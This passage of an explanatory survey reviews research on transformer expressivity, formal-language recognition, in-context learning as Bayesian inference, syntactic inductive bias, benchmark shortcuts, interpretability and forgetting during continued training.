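*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that even transformers with a fixed number of bits are Turing-complete, provided that the context window, the text available to the model at once, is long enough for the computation. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, proving that no transformer of fixed precision is Turing-complete. The papers use different definitions of such a transformer and of what it has to do.

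All of these positive results assume that the model can write any number of intermediate steps, a practice known as chain of thought. Without it, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits can solve using majority votes and basic logic in a fixed number of layers, however long the input. If the number of steps can grow as a polynomial in the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

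### Balanced brackets and other formal languages

A proof of Turing-completeness shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training will find them. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) compares a construction with trained models. A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, such as all balanced strings of brackets.

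Their construction for brackets needs a single layer. Each opening bracket counts as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. Attention gives equal weight to every position so far, so its output is the average of these values, which is the current nesting depth divided by the length of the prefix. For the string "(()())" the calculation runs as follows.

| Prefix | Value of last bracket | Depth | Attention output |
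|---|---|---|---|
| ( | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| (( | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| (() | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| (()( | +1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| (()() | −1 | 1 | 1/5 |
| (()()) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A string is balanced if the output never falls below zero and ends at zero. The string "())(" ends at zero, but the network rejects it because the output is −1/3 after the third symbol. To detect negative values, the network stores each number with its negation and applies ReLU to both. For several kinds of brackets, each balanced separately, it needs one such pair of numbers per kind. Precision is a much smaller problem here than in the Turing-completeness proof, because r bits are enough for strings of length exponential in r.

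The researchers then trained small transformers, with at most 17,888 parameters, on 27 languages. At every position the model had to predict which symbols could legally come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right. They compared the transformers with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network.

In models trained on two interleaved kinds of brackets, the attention output had a correlation of about 0.99 with the ratio of depth to length, and the attention weights were nearly uniform. Training had produced essentially the solution in the proof. The evidence comes from a few models, which the researchers chose because they were the smallest that generalised well.

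The results were different for regular languages, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. The table gives the percentage of correct strings for the best transformer variant. The LSTMs scored 100% in every case.

| Language | Lengths seen in training | Longest strings tested |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets | 100 | 100 |
| Two kinds of brackets, interleaved | 100 | 93.0 |
| Brackets nested at most two deep | 74.6 | 3.1 |
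| Brackets nested at most four deep | 90.2 | 3.3 |
| Even number of 1s among 0s and 1s (parity) | 68.7 | 0 |
| Even number of a's and nothing else | 100 | 0 |

A limit on nesting makes the task easier for a finite machine but harder for a transformer. After any run of opening brackets the average is exactly 1, so a model with only a mask cannot distinguish two brackets from three or detect when the limit has been reached. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish strings of a's by their length. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that such a model fails on these languages however many layers it has.

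Position numbers remove this obstacle in principle, but the models tended to memorise them. When the researchers removed the residual connections, which let position information bypass attention, the score on even numbers of a's fell from 100% to 1.3%. With a position signal that alternates between +1 and −1, the models solved that language at all tested lengths, but the signal did not help with strings whose length must be a multiple of four.

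Later theory has clarified which of these failures are failures of learning. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2024 theorem that transformers with a mask, no position numbers and a form of hard attention recognise exactly the star-free languages. These are the regular languages that need no counting in cycles, and they include brackets with a nesting limit. The theorem uses a different model of attention from the 2020 proof, so the two results don't contradict each other. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) reconciles many apparent contradictions in the field by comparing such assumptions.

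Computing parity, which means deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s, requires counting in cycles. Transformers can compute parity if their precision and the size of their vectors can grow with the string's length, but with a fixed number of bits and no chain of thought, no transformer can compute it for every length. A model that writes intermediate steps can do it much more easily, by recording after each symbol whether the number of 1s so far is even.

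Jiang and colleagues narrow the gap between proving that a suitable transformer exists and showing that training can produce it. Their proof of Turing-completeness uses only a restricted type of program, which corresponds to transformers that can generalise to inputs longer than those in training. To test the theory, they also trained transformers on languages that require arithmetic.

### In-context learning from the structure of text

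A language model can learn a task from its prompt even though it was trained only to predict text. In *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, Hahn and Goyal (2023) explain this ability, called in-context learning, by the way people compose text from reusable parts. Michael Hahn, a linguist and computer scientist at Saarland University, had earlier proved limits on what transformers can recognise.

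The theory assumes that a random grammar generates every document. The grammar builds a tree of operations, such as "name the capital of x", and passes objects such as France from one part of the tree to another. It can also repeat an operation for several objects, as people do in lists. The theory then considers an ideal Bayesian predictor that knows the probability of every possible document and uses the trees as its hypotheses.

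The prompt "France Paris, Japan Tokyo, Peru" could be a random jumble of words or a list made by repeatedly pairing a country with its capital. A jumble would match countries with their capitals only by coincidence, so the list soon becomes the more probable explanation, and the predictor continues with "Lima".

The main theorem bounds the expected number of mistakes the predictor makes when it answers n questions in turn, seeing the correct answers to all the earlier ones. The bound is of order Rₙ + D, where D is the number of nodes in the tree that expresses the task and Rₙ measures how much more complex it is to repeat an operation n times than to perform it once. If the grammar has a simple loop, Rₙ stays constant, so the bound does not grow with the length of the prompt. Ordinary context-free grammars, which cannot pass objects around, have no finite Rₙ for more than one repetition.

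The bound follows from how much each mistake lowers the probability that the predictor assigns to the whole series of right answers. When the predictor ranks a wrong answer highest, it gives the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so each mistake at least halves the probability of the series. That probability cannot fall below the starting probability of the true explanation. In a simplified case where the true explanation starts at 1/1,000, the predictor can make at most nine mistakes, because ten halvings would give 1/1,024, which is below 1/1,000. Trees with more nodes can start with a lower probability, so the bound can allow more mistakes.

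A second theorem covers tasks that chain two functions, such as finding a country's capital and then that city's mayor. If the predictor must answer directly, the bound depends on the complexity of the combined task. If the examples show the intermediate result before the answer, the errors at each step depend on the complexity of only one function, on average over the possible choices of the other. Showing the intermediate result after the answer doesn't have this benefit. The gain isn't guaranteed in every case, because errors at the two steps could fall on different questions and add up.

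Hahn and Goyal tested the theory in an invented world with 30 objects and 10 functions. They used random scripts with loops, variables and conditions to generate 500 million tokens of text, then trained transformers of 14 to 85 million parameters on it to predict the next token. The largest model learned to apply a function it had to infer from the prompt almost perfectly, and did better than chance on every group of tasks. More complex tasks needed more examples. Adding functions made learning harder, but adding objects did not, as the theory predicts. In-context learning never appeared without loops or variables in the scripts.

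For comparison, they trained models on text generated by a fixed set of five simple random processes, the kind of data on which Xie and colleagues had based an earlier Bayesian theory. Those models could not solve the tasks.

The clearest result came from tasks combining two functions that had never appeared together in a training script. Even the largest model failed to answer these directly, but the smallest succeeded when the intermediate result came before the answer. In a test on strings of ten letters, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 also improved more when intermediate results came before the answer than when they came after it.

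An obvious objection is that the grammar is idealised. Its scripts repeat a lot of structure within each document but share no vocabulary or grammar across documents, whereas natural language does the reverse. The theory also assumes a predictor with unlimited data and capacity, its bound contains constants that could make it uninformative in a small world, and nobody has measured D for a real task. Hahn and Goyal acknowledge that almost any theory predicts improvement with longer prompts, so the evidence for theirs comes from the effects of complexity and of intermediate steps.

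Newer work on expressive power makes the evidence from intermediate steps harder to interpret. In Hahn and Goyal's theorem, the predictor can compute anything, so the steps help only by making the task easier to identify. According to results surveyed by Kolaitis and Sengupta, written steps also let a transformer carry out computations that it probably cannot do in a single pass. When a small model fails to combine two functions, it may not have identified the task, or it may have too few layers to compute the answer, and accuracy scores alone do not show which.

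## Experiments on how language models learn and generalise

In two controlled studies, Goyal and his coauthors trained small transformers on artificial data so that they could calculate what an ideal learner would answer and compare the models' answers with it. Accuracy scores are more informative when researchers can make this comparison.

### In-context learning and the Bayesian predictor

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, trained transformers from scratch to predict the outputs of random functions, using a design by Garg and colleagues. Each prompt uses a new function, such as a weighted sum of ten numbers, and lists several inputs with their outputs. The transformer has to predict the output for one more input, and because the function is new, it can only infer the function from these examples. A typical model had 12 layers and trained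 on 32 million prompts.

The new element was a mixture of function families. The program first picks a family, such as linear functions or decision trees, and then a function from it. For the Bayesian predictor, each family is a hypothesis, so its prediction is a weighted average of the predictions under each family.

Suppose two families are equally likely at the start. The examples in the prompt have a likelihood of 0.08 under family A and 0.02 under family B, so the weights are 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8 and 0.2. If A predicts 5 and B predicts 1, the Bayesian answer is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. A model that first picked the more likely family and then used only that family's prediction would answer 5.

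The clearest test used two families of linear functions with ten inputs. The first weight was always 3 in one family and always −3 in the other, and the remaining nine weights were random. The transformer's errors almost exactly matched those of the Bayesian predictor at every prompt length. Panwar and colleagues also inferred the transformer's weights from its answers to further inputs, and these were nearly identical to the Bayesian weights. The model behaved as if it were averaging over the families, with no separate step for recognising the task. The evidence is less direct for harder mixtures, which included decision trees and small neural networks. Models trained on these mixtures did as well as models trained on a single family, but the researchers had no exact Bayesian answer for comparison.

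They also looked for an inductive bias, which is a learner's preference for one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. The functions in this experiment were sums of waves with up to ten frequencies. When every training function could contain all ten, a model that had seen only two examples favoured no particular frequency. The researchers then trained on a mixture of ten families of functions, with the lowest frequency occurring in all ten families and the highest in only one. This model favoured low frequencies until it had seen enough examples to identify the right ones. Training data with more high frequencies produced the opposite preference. Panwar and colleagues concluded that the preference came from the training data and that the transformers added no bias of their own.

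Other experiments in the same paper complicate that conclusion. In one, each function was a weighted sum of ten products of inputs. Each family used a different ten of the 55 possible products, so about 29 billion families were possible. Models trained on only ten families did badly on new ones. As the number of training families grew, up to 5,000, the models lost some accuracy on those families but came to do equally well on new ones. An exact Bayesian predictor for the training data would not lose accuracy on the training families to gain it on new ones, because it gives zero probability to every family outside the training set.

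*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied the same effect with noisy linear functions of eight inputs. It compared each transformer with two predictors. The first averages over only the functions in the training data, while the second, ridge regression, treats every linear function as possible. Transformers trained on up to about 64 functions matched the first predictor and failed on new functions, while those trained on many more matched ridge regression and solved new problems almost optimally. The turning point lay between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Below it, more training on the same functions moved a model towards the first predictor, and above it, towards ridge regression.

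Ridge regression is a Bayesian predictor with a broader prior than the training data justify, so "non-Bayesian" in the title means only that the predictions are not Bayesian with respect to the training distribution. The result still counts against the view that training data alone determine a transformer's implicit prior. Larger models needed more functions to reach the turning point, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number needed, so the network and the training method also affect the prior.

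Panwar and colleagues repeated this experiment and followed the models during training. When trained on between 128 and 2,048 functions, the models first learned to solve new problems as well as ridge regression does, then partly lost this ability as they specialised in the training functions. The researchers called this "forgetting" and suggested that models may learn the simpler, general solution first.

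Later work has shown that a model can predict functions unlike any in its training data without departing from Bayesian prediction. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) trained a model on sine waves and sloping lines, and it then predicted sloping sine waves, which it had never seen. The Bayesian predictor does the same, because it averages waves and lines, and that average can be a sloping wave. But when a prompt was very improbable under the training distribution, their networks stopped following the Bayesian prediction and copied from the nearest example.

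Matching answers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because predictors with different beliefs can give the same average. A predictor that puts all its probability on 4.2 has the same average as one that gives 5 an 80% chance and 1 a 20% chance. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, avoided this problem by having a model continue the same prompt many times and calculating which task each long continuation implied. The distribution of the results estimates the model's implicit beliefs, and continuations from an empty prompt estimate its prior. After 5 heads in 32 coin flips, the distribution was close to the exact Bayesian one. The method also reproduced the turning point and the temporary generalisation.

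Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, used the Bayesian predictor to forecast a transformer's failures. In their training data, each symbol stood for a pair of components that changed independently. They then shuffled the 64 symbols without retraining the model. For one test, they calculated from the training distribution alone that the lasting extra loss would be 2.24 bits per symbol, and the transformer's actual extra loss was 2.31. Every training sequence had freshly drawn probabilities, so there was no fixed list of tasks to memorise, and the result is compatible with that of Raventós and colleagues.

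All these experiments use far simpler data than ordinary text. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) point out that the earlier experiments on function families used small problems, simulated data and single-number answers. Their own transformer produced whole probability distributions for real datasets, of similar quality to those from standard sampling methods, but they had designed it for that purpose. Panwar and colleagues note that one clear difficulty with large language models is that the order of the examples can strongly affect a model's output. Order makes no difference to the Bayesian predictor in their tasks, and it made none to their transformer in a test with linear functions.

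### How transformers choose a rule of grammar

Ahuja, Panwar, Goyal and four other researchers also studied inductive bias in grammar. To turn "The cat does chase the dogs who don't bark" into a question, an English speaker moves "does" to the front. This result fits both a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, and a hierarchical rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary. The rules give different results for "The cat who doesn't bark does sleep", which the linear rule turns into "Doesn't the cat who bark does sleep?" A model trained only on questions like the first example could have learned either rule.

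In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues used five artificial datasets. Two involved forming questions, one in English and one in German. The others required models to turn active sentences into passive ones, change the past tense to the present, or make a verb agree with its subject. The training examples fitted both a linear rule and a hierarchical one, but the test examples fitted only the hierarchical rule, so a model using the linear rule would score 0%. The transformers had 12 to 25 million parameters, and the researchers trained each kind five times from different random starting weights.

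The researchers compared five training objectives. In language modelling, a model learns to predict every word, including the words of the original statement. Two other objectives penalise only errors in the transformed sentence. In the last two, the model predicts only the correct label or a few missing words. Nearly all the models mastered examples like those in training, but only language modelling gave high test scores on all five datasets. On English questions it averaged 76%, and some runs reached 100%. The best result for any other objective on that task was 60%, even after the researchers varied the size and shape of the models. On German questions and passives, however, one objective that ignored errors in the original statement did as well as language modelling.

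Language models tend to learn the hierarchical rule, which is surprising because choosing the first auxiliary looks simpler. Ahuja and colleagues suggested that the hierarchical rule becomes simpler when a model has to predict whole sentences, because a grammar of nested phrases can describe many sentence patterns with few rules.

They tested this idea on verb agreement by scoring four grammars. A context-free grammar builds sentences from phrases and makes each verb agree with its subject. A regular grammar builds them word by word and makes each verb agree with the nearest noun. The other two were a memorised list of sentence patterns and a one-state grammar, which lets any type of word follow any other. A grammar's score is the logarithm of its prior probability, which is higher for simpler grammars, plus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the training patterns. Scores closer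 to zero are better. They used two training sets of 50,000 sentences each, one with 120 sentence patterns and one with 12.

| Grammar | Simplicity (120 patterns) | Fit (120 patterns) | Total (120 patterns) | Total (12 patterns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| Memorised list | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

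With 120 patterns, the context-free grammar had the best total, and the transformers chose the hierarchically correct main verb almost every time. With 12 patterns, the one-state grammar had the best total, and the transformers scored about 50%, which shows no preference for either rule. Both training sets were the same size, so the difference came from the variety of their sentences.

This is a correlation across two datasets, and it depends on which grammars are compared. The context-free grammar scored better than the regular one on both training sets, so without the one-state grammar the theory would have wrongly predicted hierarchical behaviour on the smaller set. Ahuja and colleagues do not claim that the transformers contain such a grammar.

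They searched the networks for subnetworks that followed each of the two rules. In one experiment, they started with a partly trained model that scored 30% on the English question test and switched off some of its attention heads, the units that gather information from other positions, without changing any weights. One resulting subnetwork scored 100% on the test, while another scored 0% but still answered examples like those in training perfectly, as a model following the linear rule would. They could find both subnetworks during most of training, even after the full model had come to favour the hierarchical rule.

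The selection procedure used test examples, so it might have created these behaviours instead of finding them, but it found neither subnetwork in networks with random weights. When the researchers added 10,000 training examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find the linear subnetwork, even after trying 128 settings of the procedure. They also found neither subnetwork in models with a single head per layer, and it remains unexplained why these models still averaged about 70% on the test.

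Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis showed in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) that language modelling alone is not enough for a model to learn the hierarchical rule. In half of the original training examples, the model had to copy a statement, and some of these statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "The cat who doesn't bark does sleep". When Qin and colleagues removed all such sentences, none of their 50 training runs learned the rule. With mixed data, some runs settled at 100% or 0% on the test and others kept switching between the rules. An average of 76% can therefore combine results from very different models, and five runs are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) uses 80 runs per setting to study this variation.

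Other studies support the importance of varied data. Standard models had seemed unable to use a new word in familiar constructions on one benchmark. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra, Goyal and colleagues (2022) made simple changes to the benchmark's training data, and the same kinds of model then solved it almost perfectly. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reports that new sentence structures are not much harder for transformers than new words, and that earlier tests suggested otherwise because their training data contained fewer types of structure than of words.

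### Shortcuts, activations and forgetting

Goyal had earlier studied shortcuts in school arithmetic. In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) removed the question from problems written for children in grade four or below. The leading solvers still gave the expected answer to a large fraction of them. A solver that sees only "Asha had 8 pens and gave 3 to Ravi", for example, can reasonably guess 8 − 3. The researchers then built SVAMP, a set of problems made by varying existing ones. A variation on Asha's problem might ask how many pens Ravi received. The best solvers did substantially worse on SVAMP than on the older benchmarks. Current language models routinely solve arithmetic problems at this level, so those scores are now of historical interest. Removing the question is still a useful check on a benchmark, but it can show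 only that a shortcut exists, and a model given the full problem may not rely on it.

Researchers can find out more directly what a model uses by examining its activations, the lists of numbers its parts pass to one another. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) interpret an activation by finding other inputs that produce nearly the same one. If all these inputs have John as their subject but otherwise differ, the activation encodes the subject and little else. A second network generates candidate inputs, and the researchers run each through the original model to check that its activation is similar.

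Huang and colleagues applied the method to a small transformer that added three-digit numbers with 98% accuracy. To produce the first digit of the answer, the model used the hundreds and tens digits, but it did not reliably use the ones digits. The ones digits matter in a sum such as 362 + 439, where 2 + 9 carries into the tens column and makes that column carry too. Failing to use them accounted for all the model's mistakes. The researchers confirmed the flow of information by replacing activations with those from other sums and measuring the effect on the output. The largest model they examined was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and they studied only a small set of its attention heads. In a much larger model, researchers would first need to narrow down which parts to examine.

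Two further projects examine what models forget when training continues on new material. For *CurLL*, Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues (2025) used a language model to generate 23.4 billion tokens of stories, questions and instructions in five stages, based on school curricula for children up to about ten. They trained a 135-million-parameter model on the stages in order, and another on the same material shuffled. The model trained in order did better on the latest stages but worse on earlier ones. It forgot most in subjects that later stages rarely build on, such as digital literacy. Because the two models had the same data and settings, the comparison isolates the effect of order. But the language model that wrote the material also graded the answers, so any weaknesses it has could affect both. The researchers caution that forgetting may work differently in models with billions of parameters.

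The second project used models of that size. In *Exploring Two-Phase Continual Instruction Fine-tuning for Multilingual Adaptation in Large Language Models*, Aggarwal, Damle and colleagues (2026), including Goyal, took versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B that had already learned to follow English instructions and trained them further on instructions in several languages. When the new instructions resembled the English ones, the models got better at other languages and kept or improved their English. Their English got worse when the new instructions were of a different kind. The researchers traced this loss to changes in the models' internal representations and reduced it by freezing some layers or mixing in generated examples that stood in for the earlier training data. These experiments are closer to practice than CurLL but less controlled, because the researchers did not choose the text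 used to train the two models originally.
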